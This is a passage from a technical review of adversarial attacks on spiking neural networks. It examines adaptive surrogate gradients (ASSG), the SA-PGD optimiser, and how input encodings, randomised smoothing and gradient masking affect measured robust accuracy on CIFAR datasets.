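A neuron's distance from its threshold changes as the attack alters the image, so the attacker needs to control the average of G. The derivation relies on G being concave, meaning that its slope never increases. If x grows slightly, G gains a thin strip of area on each side of the threshold, so its slope is 2g(x). This slope never increases because g never rises with distance from the threshold. Wang and colleagues prove concavity by comparing average slopes over neighbouring intervals. This proof also covers surrogates with jumps, such as the rectangle.

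For a concave function, Jensen's inequality holds that the average of the function's values is at most its value at the average input. If X is the neuron's distance from the threshold and G now stands for the surrogate with sharpness 1, then

E[G(αX)] ≤ G(α·E[X])

To keep the average vanishing degree at or below a target A, it is therefore enough to choose

α ≤ G⁻¹(A) / E[X]

For the arctangent, G⁻¹(A) = (2/π)·tan(πA/2), which is about 3.07 at A = 0.87. A neuron with a mean distance of 0.5 can have a sharpness of up to about 6, and one with a mean distance of 0.1 can have up to about 31. Wang and colleagues use the largest value the bound allows, because a sharper surrogate is closer to the true derivative.

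The actual average can be well below the upper bound. Suppose a neuron is 0.1 from its threshold half the time and 0.9 from it the other half. Its mean distance is 0.5, so α is about 6, and G is 0.49 at the near position and 0.93 at the far one. The average of G is then 0.71, while the bound is 0.87.

The theory also leaves the choice of A open, and the same A has different effects with different surrogate shapes. With A = 0.87 and a mean distance of 0.5, a neuron at that distance passes a gradient of 0.87 under a rectangular surrogate but only 0.13 under the arctangent. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the best target by trial.

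### A sharpness for every neuron

The adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) applies this bound separately to every neuron, time step and image. It estimates the mean distance during the attack from two running averages. If u_k is the neuron's potential minus its threshold at iteration k, the updates with the paper's settings are

M_k = 0.9·M_(k−1) + 0.1·|u_k|

D_k = 0.9·D_(k−1) + 0.1·| |u_k| − M_k |

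α_k = G⁻¹(A) / (M_k + 1.5·D_k)

M estimates the mean distance, and D measures how much the distance fluctuates, so a neuron whose distance fluctuates more gets a somewhat flatter surrogate. The printed formula for D lacks the absolute value bars around u_k, but the text describes the deviation of the absolute distance. M starts at 1 and D at 0.

Given these starting values, the attack begins with a wide surrogate everywhere and sharpens it only gradually. For a neuron that stays 0.1 from its threshold, the arctangent's sharpness at A = 0.87 is 3.0 after the first iteration, 3.5 after ten, 22 after 50 and nearly 31 after 100. An attack that stopped at ten steps would hardly use the adaptation. This fits the loss curves that Wang and colleagues recorded, in which STBP and HART raised the loss faster than ASSG at first but then levelled off, while ASSG kept raising it and overtook them.

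Once the averages have settled, a neuron at its usual distance from its threshold passes a gradient inversely proportional to that distance, for example 0.63 at 0.1 and 0.13 at 0.5. Over five layers, a path whose neurons are all 0.1 from their thresholds gets about 3,100 times the weight of a path whose neurons are all 0.5 away. This factor is between those for the flat and the sharp fixed arctangents compared earlier. A neuron that is usually 0.5 away also passes about 13 times its usual gradient when it comes within 0.1, so ASSG gives neurons more weight when a small change in potential could switch them.

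Lun and colleagues' potential-dependent surrogate also adapts to the network, but its width depends on the spread of potentials across a batch of images. Wang and colleagues found that the sharpness values ASSG reached for different images correlated only weakly, so one setting for a whole batch would fit few of them well. They also checked that the bound works in practice. With a fixed arctangent, the neurons' vanishing degrees spread widely, while with ASSG and a target of 0.87 they clustered around 0.867.

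### An optimiser for inexact gradients

PGD and APGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If the sign flips at every iteration because the gradient is poor, PGD still moves the pixel a full step each time, back and forth. Stable adaptive projected gradient descent (SA-PGD), the second half of the method, instead works much like Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. It keeps two running averages for each pixel, one of the gradient and one of its square. In outline,

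m_k = 0.5·m_(k−1) + 0.5·∇L

v_k = 0.8·v_(k−1) + 0.2·(∇L)²

and the pixel moves in proportion to m_k/√v_k. A pixel with a steady gradient moves by a full step, whatever the gradient's size. One whose gradient alternates between +1 and −1 moves by only about a third of a step, because the average m mostly cancels out.

SA-PGD also clips each update to limit how far a pixel can move in one iteration, and it shrinks the step size during the run as APGD does. To isolate the effect of clipping, Wang and colleagues built an otherwise similar attack without it. With ASSG gradients, the unclipped version beat APGD at low iteration counts but fell behind it in longer runs. They attribute its weaker results in longer runs to updates that overshoot the permitted region and destabilise the later stages. PGD and FGSM with momentum did clearly worse, and SA-PGD was the strongest at every iteration count.

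### What the success rates count

Wang and colleagues report attack success rates without defining them. One network classified 78.69% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the strongest attack in the main comparison had a reported success rate of 88.44%. That rate cannot be the share of all test images that the attack newly fooled the network on, because the network already misclassified 21.31% of them before the attack.

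The results on CIFAR10-DVS, the event-camera dataset, rule out a success rate calculated only over correctly classified images, which is how Bu and colleagues calculate it. Every success rate there is a multiple of 0.1%, as expected from a count over all 1,000 images of the usual test set. The networks classified only about 800 of those images correctly, and fractions of about 800 would not consistently be multiples of 0.1%.

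The success rate must therefore be the share of all test images that the network gets wrong under attack, including those it got wrong before. Robust accuracy is 100% minus this rate, or 11.56% for the network above. If the rate covered only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy would be 9.1%. These rates are not comparable with those in the previous section because they include errors the network makes without any attack, which are 21.31% of images for this network.

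### Results at 8/255

The main target was a 19-layer spiking residual network with LIF neurons, direct encoding and four time steps. Wang and colleagues trained it in four ways on images attacked with five steps of PGD. Plain adversarial training uses those images alone. Regularised adversarial training (RAT, the method behind SNN-RAT) also limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. A third method adds a penalty that makes the gradient with respect to the pixels sparse, and TRADES balances clean accuracy against stability under attack.

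The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, converted from the published attack success rates. Each attack ran for 100 iterations with a budget of 8/255. All columns use APGD except the last, which combines ASSG with SA-PGD.

| Network | Clean | RGA | Potential-dependent | STBP | HART | ASSG | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 78.69 | 36.06 | 30.69 | 24.62 | 22.78 | 15.94 | 11.56 |
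| CIFAR-10, RAT | 80.03 | 38.95 | 32.62 | 29.19 | 26.85 | 18.51 | 13.56 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse gradients | 77.93 | 47.38 | 43.80 | 39.18 | 34.23 | 26.24 | 23.00 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.06 | 43.03 | 40.85 | 33.73 | 29.37 | 24.09 | 20.44 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 51.90 | 17.50 | 15.79 | 11.78 | 10.12 | 8.40 | 6.81 |

On the first network, STBP with APGD succeeded on 75.38% of images and the new method on 88.44%, so robust accuracy fell by more than half, from 24.62% to 11.56%. Two thirds of that drop came from the gradient and one third from the optimiser. The better optimiser did not help without a better gradient, since replacing APGD with SA-PGD left STBP 0.27 points weaker on this network. HART was already a stronger attack than STBP on all these networks, so the comparison with STBP slightly overstates the new method's gain, which is about 11 points over HART with APGD and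 13 over STBP.

Much of ASSG's advantage over STBP does not depend on adapting the surrogate to each neuron. As a control, Wang and colleagues searched for the best single sharpness for the arctangent and used it for every neuron and image. With SA-PGD, this fixed surrogate left 15.96% robust accuracy, compared with 24.89% for STBP and 11.56% for ASSG. Tuning one number therefore closed about two thirds of the gap, and the share was similar on CIFAR-100. An evaluator with ordinary attack code could have found most of the extra adversarial examples by tuning the sharpness.

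Adapting the sharpness made the choice of surrogate shape less important. Across five shapes, robust accuracy ranged from 15.96% to 22.10% with the best fixed sharpness for each, and from 10.47% to 13.18% with ASSG. The triangular surrogate gave the strongest attack, slightly ahead of the arctangent in the main results.

The gap was wider on a 43-layer version of the residual network, where STBP with APGD left 27.21% robust accuracy and the new method left 8.57%. STBP made this network look more robust than the 19-layer one, but it was less robust.

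### When the neuron changes

Wang and colleagues also ran a longer attack on networks with other neurons, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. LIF-2 in the next table is the leaky neuron used in most earlier attack papers. It does not scale its input by 1 − λ. The parallel spiking neuron (PSN) computes its potential at each time step as a learned weighted sum of its inputs at all time steps, instead of updating it step by step. It has no reset and learns a separate threshold for each step. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

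| Neuron | Time steps | Clean | HART, APGD | STBP, APGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 4 | 78.69 | 22.78 | 24.62 | 11.56 |
| LIF | 8 | 78.98 | 28.08 | 29.94 | 20.26 |
| LIF-2 | 4 | 79.68 | 28.01 | 28.07 | 17.60 |
| IF | 4 | 77.21 | 35.86 | 24.62 | 9.53 |
| PSN | 4 | 77.37 | 55.29 | 21.51 | 1.44 |

On the parallel neurons, HART succeeded on 44.71% of images and the new method on 98.56%. An evaluator who relied on HART would have reported 55% robust accuracy for a network that keeps only 1.4% under the new method. HART's formulas assume that a neuron leaks and resets, and the parallel neuron does neither in the usual way. RGA can't run on it. ASSG needs only the distance between potential and threshold, which any neuron with a threshold has.

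STBP doesn't assume a particular neuron either, yet the network kept 21.51% accuracy against it, so about 20 points of the network's apparent robustness came from the attacker's surrogate. Wang and colleagues call this false robustness. They trained the parallel network with a fairly sharp arctangent (α = 4) and the others with a wide triangle, which may be why attacks using the training surrogate missed so much here.

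Under the strongest attack, the leaky networks kept more accuracy than the network without leak, and networks run for eight time steps kept more than those run for four. Neither result settles the old argument about leak. Each configuration was tested on a single network, and the networks also differed in input scaling. The surrogate gradient can also accumulate more error over a longer run, so the extra accuracy at eight steps might only reflect a weaker attack. ASSG was the most effective attack in all the tests with direct encoding, but HART was slightly more effective with Poisson input.

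### Why RGA and the potential-dependent surrogate fell behind

On all the adversarially trained LIF networks above, RGA and the potential-dependent surrogate of Lun and colleagues were weaker attacks than plain STBP. On the first network, they left 36.06% and 30.69% robust accuracy, while STBP left 24.62%. Bu and colleagues had concluded that RGA is more effective than the earlier attack with STBP gradients, and Lun and colleagues had found large gains for their surrogate. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to iteration counts. They argue that the earlier papers compared the methods with PGD runs of at most ten iterations, and that the higher success rates "may simply reflect a faster loss increase" in those first steps.

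The explanation is plausible. A smooth but approximate gradient can point in a good general direction from the clean image, and early in the attack almost any such direction raises the loss. But an attack that follows gradient signs within a fixed budget stops making progress once every pixel has reached the limit in the direction the gradient pushes it. More iterations then change little unless the gradient changes, and a gradient with a consistent error keeps pushing pixels to the same limits. ASSG's surrogate keeps changing as the averages settle, so later iterations can still move pixels in new directions.

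The number of iterations cannot be the whole explanation, however, because RGA was already less effective than STBP in Hao and colleagues' ten-step attacks on an adversarially trained network. The kind of network attacked therefore matters too.

The results for the potential-dependent surrogate are harder to reconcile. Lun and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network, and their surrogate succeeded more than twice as often as the training surrogate. But "STBP" usually means attacking with the surrogate from training, so it is a different attack in each paper. The triangular surrogate that Wang and colleagues trained with extends a distance of 1 on either side of the threshold. Lun and colleagues found that wider surrogates gave stronger one-step attacks, so a wide training surrogate makes STBP a harder baseline to beat.

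Neuron type does not explain the ranking, which was the same on LIF-2, the type that both earlier papers used. RGA left 36.48% robust accuracy there, the potential-dependent surrogate 34.18% and STBP 28.07%. Tuning may partly explain the ranking. Wang and colleagues kept RGA and the potential-dependent surrogate at their published settings, but tried nine values of the target A for ASSG and reported the best for each network. They note that the result depends little on A.

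### How many iterations are enough

Liu, Liu and colleagues at Peking University provide independent evidence on iteration counts in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026). They attacked directly encoded networks with 8 time steps, which served as baselines for a new encoding. They tried several surrogates with both STBP and RGA gradients, and reported the strongest combination at 10, 30 and 50 steps of PGD. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent at 8/255. WRN-16 is a wide residual network.

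| Network and training | Clean | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 89.81 | 17.18 | 14.46 | 14.06 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, RAT | 90.44 | 19.05 | 13.84 | 13.15 |
| WRN-16, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 91.18 | 18.64 | 15.54 | 15.17 |
| WRN-16, CIFAR-10, RAT | 92.14 | 20.45 | 14.05 | 13.12 |
| WRN-16, CIFAR-100, adversarial | 67.99 | 10.92 | 8.92 | 8.30 |
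| WRN-16, CIFAR-100, RAT | 68.16 | 11.62 | 7.74 | 7.10 |

Going from 10 to 50 attack steps removed about a fifth of the robust accuracy of the networks with plain adversarial training and about a third or more with RAT. RAT therefore went from leading in all three pairs to trailing in all three. Most of the loss came between 10 and 30 steps, so with these gradients the attack had largely converged by 50.

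Attacks with ASSG have not converged even after 100 iterations. Wang and colleagues ran theirs for up to 1,000, and the success rate was still rising slowly at the end for every optimiser they tried. The loss under ASSG with SA-PGD only began to level off at around 1,000. Increasing the weight on D from 1.5 to 3.5, the largest value they tested, lowered the first network's robust accuracy from 11.56% to 10.70%. Özdenizci and Legenstein counted an image as robust only if it survived every gradient method in their ensemble, but Wang and colleagues did not apply this test. All these robust accuracies are therefore upper limits.

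Wang and colleagues take the need for so many iterations as a sign that adversarial examples for spiking networks are inherently hard to generate. That difficulty may slow an attacker down, but it doesn't make the network robust, because the adversarial examples exist however long it takes to find them.

The search is practical for an evaluator. With ASSG, 100 steps on a batch of 256 images took 15.4 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor, about a third longer than with STBP, and used 43% more memory. At that speed, 100 steps on the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about ten minutes. Trying all nine target classes would take an hour and a half, and a single run of 1,000 steps slightly longer.

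### Limits of the evidence

The main results all come from one group, which trained the networks it attacked. Its claim that the field has overestimated the robustness of spiking networks therefore rests on new versions of published defences, not on the published models. Versions of the same defence can differ considerably. The RAT network of Wang and colleagues has 80.03% clean accuracy, while Liu and colleagues reached 90.44% with the same method on another architecture. Running ASSG on networks that other groups have released would be informative, as Özdenizci and Legenstein did when they re-attacked the original SNN-RAT model.

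The main comparison includes no ordinary network with the same architecture and training, so the robust accuracy of 11.56% shows that this spiking network is weak, but not whether spikes made it weaker or stronger. All the images were also small, at most 32 × 32 pixels for the photographs, so the results do not show what ASSG adds on large images.

No other group appears to have published a replication of the ASSG results by early October 2026. Liu and colleagues do not cite the ASSG paper, though they cite another 2026 paper by the same authors. Their evaluation uses neither ASSG nor SA-PGD, so their longer runs support the conclusion about iteration counts but do not test the adaptive surrogate.

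Short attacks also remain common in new defence papers. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (October 2026) reports seven-step attacks with PGD and with a variant that starts from the clean image instead of a random point. In *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (July 2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues used FGSM, and PGD with 7 and 10 steps. Their comparison included networks with parallel spiking neurons, the type on which Wang and colleagues found the largest gap between weak and strong attacks.

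Zhang and colleagues' own neuron builds on the parallel one and can emit up to four spikes at once. They set its surrogate gradient to zero whenever the potential is below the threshold. If the attacks used that surrogate too, the attacker received no gradient from any neuron below its threshold, including those that a small change to the image could have made fire.

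## Do random or precisely timed spikes protect a network?

Most networks in the last two sections received their pixels directly, so the attacker only had to approximate the spikes inside the network. Poisson encoding converts the pixels into random spikes before the first layer, while a timing code converts each pixel's brightness into the time of a spike. Both add a step without a usable derivative. Some researchers consider the encoding itself a source of robustness, as Sharmin and colleagues did for Poisson input in 2020. *MPD-SGR* (2025) still describes "the stochastic nature of neural coding" as a factor that researchers consider critical.

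### Getting a gradient through a random encoder

The average output of a Poisson-encoded pixel is its brightness x, so the derivative of that average with respect to x is 1. Bu and colleagues use this to attack the encoder. They run the network forward on a random draw of spikes, then set the encoder's derivative to 1 in the backward pass. Researchers call this a straight-through estimate because the error passes through the encoder unchanged. If the errors at a pixel's four spike inputs are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0, the pixel receives their sum, 0.4, and the attack uses the sign of that sum.

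A second draw of spikes from the same image gives different errors and perhaps a different sign. Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye and three co-authors introduced in 2018 for ordinary networks, therefore averages the gradient over K draws before each step:

G = (1/K)·Σ ∇L(f(P_k(x)))

Here P_k(x) is the k-th random spike train for image x, and f is the network that follows the encoder. Suppose the average gradient at some pixel is 0.3 times its standard deviation across draws. A single draw then gives the right sign about 62% of the time, an average of 10 draws about 83%, and an average of 100 draws 99.9%. Averaging K draws takes K backward passes for every attack step.

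Averaging removes the noise but not the error of the approximation. The expected loss of a Poisson-encoded network does have a true derivative, because a small change in brightness changes the odds of each spike smoothly. For one pixel it is

∂E[L]/∂x = Σ (E[L | spike at t] − E[L | no spike at t])

with the sum running over the time steps. The straight-through estimate replaces each difference with a slope that has already passed through the surrogate gradients of every layer, so it can be wrong however many draws the attacker averages. Computing the differences directly would take about 12,000 forward runs per draw for a 32 × 32 colour image and four time steps, one for each spike that could be switched.

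### One draw and many draws

Bu and colleagues attacked a Poisson-encoded VGG-11 with the straight-through estimate and a single draw per step. The table compares it with the directly encoded network with the same architecture and non-leaky neurons, and 16 time steps. The white-box success rates at 8/255 are percentages of the images that each network had classified correctly.

| Input | Clean accuracy | FGSM, STBP | FGSM, RGA | PGD, STBP | PGD, RGA |
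|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 93.03 | 85.3 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Poisson | 86.72 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| Poisson, 32 steps in the attack | 86.72 | 56.8 | 60.5 | – | – |

On the Poisson network, five steps of PGD succeeded less often than the single step of FGSM, which is a warning sign of a masked gradient. PGD also did worse when Bu and colleagues made the attack images on a separately trained network, where PGD with STBP gradients succeeded 37.1% of the time and FGSM 40.9%.

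Noise can cause such a reversal. FGSM moves each pixel by 8/255 at once, while PGD in these tests moved it in five steps of 2/255, and steps with opposite signs cancel. If each sign is right 62% of the time, FGSM moves a pixel by an average of 1.9/255 in the harmful direction and PGD by 2.2/255. When PGD starts from a random point, the perturbation limit cuts off part of that movement and the average falls to about 1.8/255, which removes nearly all the benefit of repeated steps.

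The attack in the last row of the table used twice as many time steps. This is a simple form of averaging, since each step adds a new random spike, and it raised the success rate with both gradients. So at least some of the attacks in the second row failed because the attacker's gradients were noisy.

Wang and colleagues attacked Poisson networks with proper averaging, using 10 draws at each of 50 iterations. Their networks had four time steps and were adversarially trained. The next table gives robust accuracy against SA-PGD in per cent, converted from published attack success rates that count every wrong answer as a success. The attacks on the direct networks ran for 100 iterations.

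| Dataset and input | Clean | STBP | HART | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, direct | 78.69 | 24.89 | 20.51 | 11.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Poisson | 71.81 | 39.36 | 36.40 | 37.16 |
| CIFAR-100, direct | 51.90 | 11.74 | 9.20 | 6.81 |
| CIFAR-100, Poisson | 44.97 | 19.27 | 18.85 | 18.99 |

On the CIFAR-10 Poisson network, HART succeeded on 63.60% of images and ASSG on 62.84%, whereas ASSG was ahead by nine points on the direct network. Poisson encoding lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points on each dataset. Under the strongest attack on each network, it raised robust accuracy by 25 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100.

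That gain is probably overstated, because the attack on the Poisson networks had half as many iterations and ASSG could hardly adapt in them. For Poisson input, Wang and colleagues slowed the running averages that set each neuron's sharpness, raising their factor from 0.9 to 0.99, and updated them only once per iteration. The average distance from the threshold starts at 1, and that starting value still has 61% of the weight after 50 iterations. If a neuron stayed 0.1 from its threshold, its sharpness would start at about 3.1 and end at 2.9, while against direct input it reaches 22 in the same number of iterations. Against Poisson input, ASSG was therefore close to an ordinary wide arctangent.

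The gradients also seem to have stayed noisy after 10 draws. On the CIFAR-10 Poisson network, SA-PGD, which takes smaller steps on pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign, beat APGD by 0.8 to 4.2 points with all six gradients. On the direct network, it helped much less with every gradient except HART and ASSG, and with two of them it did slightly worse than APGD.

HART allows a comparison without ASSG, and there the Poisson network still led by 16 points on CIFAR-10. Part of that lead is probably real, since random spikes do hide some of the perturbation, but how much is uncertain. Repeating the attack with 10, 30 and 100 draws until the result stops changing would settle that. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured for HART, 100 iterations on the full CIFAR-10 test set would take a little over an hour with 10 draws and about 12 hours with 100.

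A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Bu and colleagues' undefended network kept 34.2% robust accuracy against their best attack, FGSM with RGA and doubled time steps, which uses one gradient calculation per image. Wang and colleagues measured 36.4% on a network with adversarial training, against an attack that used 500 gradient calculations per image. The architectures and time steps differ, but ordinary training is unlikely to have made a network nearly as robust as training on attacked images did.

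### What the noise costs

The randomness that protects a rate-encoded network also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Mukhoty, Alquabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, treat it as known that rate-encoded networks are more robust than direct-encoded ones but less accurate on clean images, and name the input noise as a key reason. At each time step, the spike from a pixel of intensity x has variance x·(1 − x), which is zero for black and white pixels and highest for mid-grey ones.

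Random spikes help against random noise. *Light-induced giant random telegraph noise in CuScP2S6/MoS2 heterostructures*, a materials-science paper on a device that generates random spikes, compared a random encoder with one that spaces spikes evenly. Both networks ran for 300 steps on 1,000 handwritten digits. When strong Gaussian noise was added to the images, accuracy fell from about 98% to 57% with even spacing and from 99% to 78% with random spikes. But random noise is a very weak attack, so the test has little bearing on adversarial examples.

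Designers can also put the randomness inside the network. *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense* draws the neurons' time constants, which set their leak, at random. The paper compares this network with one whose leak is fixed and one that learns a separate leak for each neuron. All three had RAT training, and the attacks used 50 steps with 10 draws each. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

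| Leak | Clean | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 89.55 | 41.13 | 26.44 |
| Learned for each neuron | 89.38 | 41.34 | 26.51 |
| Random | 90.16 | 40.40 | 38.68 |

Judged by the lowest accuracy in each row, random leak adds 12 points, and the paper concludes that the uncertainty protects the network. But under PGD, the random network was the weakest of the three. Its whole advantage appears under APGD, which uses the measured loss to set its step size and choose its restart points. In a random network, a high loss may just be a lucky draw, so APGD chooses these badly. On CIFAR-100, APGD was slightly weaker than PGD against the random network (23.64% accuracy against 23.28%), while on the fixed one it lowered accuracy from 23.29% to 14.61%. On the networks without randomness, APGD found many adversarial images that PGD had missed. It may be missing just as many on the random network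 because the loss it measures is noisy.

### A guarantee in place of an attack

Randomness allows proofs of robustness that hold against any attack within a stated limit. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier many times on noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input cannot change the result. Poisson encoding already adds noise, and at ICLR 2024 Mukhoty and other researchers used this to prove a guarantee for rate-encoded spiking networks. It covers perturbations with a small L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

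A simple argument shows where such a guarantee comes from. Generate each spike by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and firing if it is below the pixel's brightness. Use the same random numbers for the clean image and the altered one. The two spike trains differ at a given pixel and step only if the number falls between the old and the new brightness, which has probability |δ_i| if the attacker changes pixel i by δ_i. Over T steps and all pixels, the chance that any spike differs is at most T·Σ|δ_i|. If no spike differs, the network gives the same answer, so the probability of each answer can shift by no more than this amount. With p_A the probability of the most frequent answer and p_B that of the next, the vote is safe as long as

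Σ|δ_i| < (p_A − p_B) / (2T)

For a network with four time steps that gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5%, the radius is 0.9/8, or about 0.11. An attacker could change a single pixel value by 28 on the 0–255 scale without changing the outcome of the vote. But an attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 has an L1 norm of 96, more than 800 times the radius.

A sharper calculation improves the guarantee for some images, but not enough. If every value in an image is mid-grey, four time steps give 12,288 chances of a spike at 50% each, for an average count of 6,144 with a standard deviation of 55. A network that answers "cat" unless the count exceeds about 6,273 would say "cat" 99% of the time. An attacker who brightens every value by 2.7/255 raises the average count to 6,273, and the vote is tied. Real networks don't work like this, but a guarantee based only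 on the 99% figure has to allow for one that does. At 8/255 the count would rise by 386, or seven standard deviations, and no realistic margin covers that. More time steps lower the limit further, from 2.7/255 to about 1.3/255 with 16 steps, which classify clean images better.

The guarantee also applies only to the vote over many runs, not to a single run. To establish with 99.9% confidence that a network gives the same answer at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs 688 runs that all agree. Hundreds of runs per image would use up much of the energy that spiking networks save. A single run is only likely to give the protected answer. That answer may also be wrong, since the proof shows only that it is stable. RSC-SNN presents smoothing as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

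### Codes that use the moment of the spike

Networks with direct or Poisson input carry most of their information in firing rates, as the shuffling test of Bu and colleagues showed. Other codes put the information in the timing. The simplest is time-to-first-spike coding, in which each pixel fires once and a brighter pixel fires earlier. *System-level FPGA validation of a trainable and robust multiplier-free spiking neural network* gives the rule

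t = 255 − P

where P is the pixel's intensity from 0 to 255. A pixel of 200 fires at step 55, and an attacker who raises it to 208 moves the spike to step 47. The paper, on implementing such networks in hardware, calls the code highly sensitive to noise because it relies on a single spike.

Timing does not have to deprive the attacker of a gradient. If a neuron's potential rises from a value v at a steady slope b, it reaches the threshold θ at time

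t = (θ − v)/b

so the firing time has an exact derivative with respect to v, equal to −1/b. The neuron's output, unlike a spike count, moves smoothly. *High-performance deep spiking neural networks with 0.3 spikes per neuron* uses neurons with a fixed slope to train deep networks of this kind. Their training follows the same path as that of networks of rectified linear units, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three other datasets is identical. The paper does not deal with attacks, but it has a consequence for them. Where a timing network computes the same function as an ordinary one, it has the same adversarial examples, and the attacker can find them with the ordinary gradient. Precise timing by itself therefore gives no protection. Any protection has to come from rounding spike times to a few steps, or from reading the answer before all the spikes have arrived.

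Ding, Yu and colleagues rely on precise spike timing in *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They encode the information that matters most for the task early in the spike sequence and let the network answer early, so perturbations in later steps have less effect. They add training algorithms that teach the network to use the order of spikes, and a fusion encoding that combines several codes to recover accuracy on unaltered images. They report up to twice the robustness of conventional networks on CIFAR-10.

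Stopping early reduces the number of pixels an attacker can use. Under the rule above, if the network is read out after step 63, only pixels of 192 or more have fired. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 can then influence the answer only through pixels that started at 184 or more. But the network has no information about the pixels that haven't fired, except that they are darker.

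However, the attacker changes the image before the encoder processes it, so an encoder that sends the important information first also sends the important part of the attack first. Answering early protects the network mainly against an attacker who optimises for the wrong time step. If the attack computes its loss from the output after the full run but the network answers after a quarter of it, the pixel changes that increase the late error may not increase the early one. The network will then look robust only because of this mismatch. The attacker can avoid it by computing the loss at the step where the network answers, as the windowed attack of Kang and colleagues does for its first steps.

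The doubling on CIFAR-10 is therefore reliable only to the extent that the attack suited the spike code. A fair test would differentiate through the encoder, target the early readout, and run long enough for the loss to level off. "Up to twice" is also a best case, and it is relative to the accuracy of the undefended network. Many undefended networks in the earlier sections kept less than 5% accuracy under PGD, and doubling that would still leave less than 10%.

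### Sparse gradients in a phase-coded network

Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, make a stronger claim for timing. They found that spiking residual networks trained without any defence, using phase coding over 10 time steps, were more robust to PGD than networks trained with SNN-RAT.

In phase coding, a spike at step t has weight 2^(−t) until the cycle repeats, so the spikes give the pixel's brightness in binary. With a cycle of eight steps, a brightness of 0.6 is roughly 153/256, or 10011001, and the pixel fires at steps 1, 4, 5 and 8. At certain values, a small change in brightness changes many spikes. Raising a pixel from 127/256 (01111111) to 128/256 (10000000) replaces spikes at steps 2 to 8 with a single spike at step 1, although the weighted sum barely changes. An attacker who can change brightness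 by up to 8 levels can therefore add or remove the heaviest spike of any pixel within 8 levels of the middle of the range.

The attacks were FGSM and seven-step PGD at 8/255, with a step size of 0.01. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The SNN-RAT figures are the originally published ones.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet18, max pooling | 73.78 | 46.99 | 34.33 |
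| SEW-ResNet18, average pooling | 75.76 | 45.71 | 25.72 |
| SEW-ResNet50, max pooling | 73.34 | 51.09 | 40.55 |
| SEW-ResNet50, average pooling | 75.28 | 49.88 | 33.29 |
| SNN-RAT WRN-16 | 92.69 | 50.78 | 22.71 |

The SEW-ResNet50 with max pooling was 18 points more accurate than SNN-RAT under PGD but 19 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 38.91%, against 69.32% for SNN-RAT. Luu and Luu attribute the robustness to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. The theory behind this compares an attack with random noise. To a first approximation, a sign attack with budget ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, while random signs change it by about ε times the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio of the first to the second cannot exceed the square root of the number of nonzero entries, so sparser gradients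 limit an attack's advantage over noise.

Max pooling is one source of zeros in the gradient, because it keeps the largest value in each small window and passes the error back only to that position. When Luu and Luu replaced it with average pooling, which spreads the error over the window, gradients became denser, clean accuracy rose about 2 points, and accuracy under PGD fell 7 to 9 points.

That experiment fits gradient masking as well as it fits their explanation. If the pooling works on spikes, a window contains only zeros and ones. When all nine neurons in a window are silent, any one of them could switch the output on, but max pooling sends the gradient to only one, so the attacker learns nothing about the other eight. Changing the pooling moved FGSM accuracy by only about 1 point in the table, while the denser gradient made the iterated attack much stronger. An attacker can test for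 gradient masking by keeping max pooling in the forward pass and using the derivative of average pooling in the backward pass.

The bound on the attacker's advantage also applies to the network's true gradient, which is zero almost everywhere here because both the encoder and the spikes are step functions. Luu and Luu instead measured the density of the surrogate gradient. They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their comparison, and they checked that the size of the gradients stays stable from layer to layer. This rules out vanishing or exploding gradients, but it does not show that the gradients have the right direction.

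The description of the attack gives the budget, the step size and the number of iterations, but not the substitute used for the encoder's derivative. A straight-through estimate based on the weighted sum would treat the step from 127 to 128 as tiny, although it rewrites the spike train, so the estimate would match the code poorly where the code is most fragile. Still, the gradient did get through the encoder in some form. Two deeper networks of another design, Spiking-ResNet34 and Spiking-ResNet50, received the same phase-coded input on CIFAR-100, and PGD reduced them from a clean accuracy of barely 21% to 1.6% and 2.4%, so the code alone did not protect them. An attack with several surrogates and a few hundred steps, along with a black-box attack, would show how much of the 40.55% is left.

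### Bursts

The burst-firing neuron of Zhang and colleagues can emit up to four spikes at once, so its output at each step has five levels instead of two. This makes the network more like an ordinary one with coarsely rounded activations. Bursts carry information in the number of spikes, so results on them do not test whether random or precisely timed spikes protect a network. The paper's attacks were also short, so it is unclear how much robustness the extra levels add.

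## How are networks attacked when the input itself consists of spikes?

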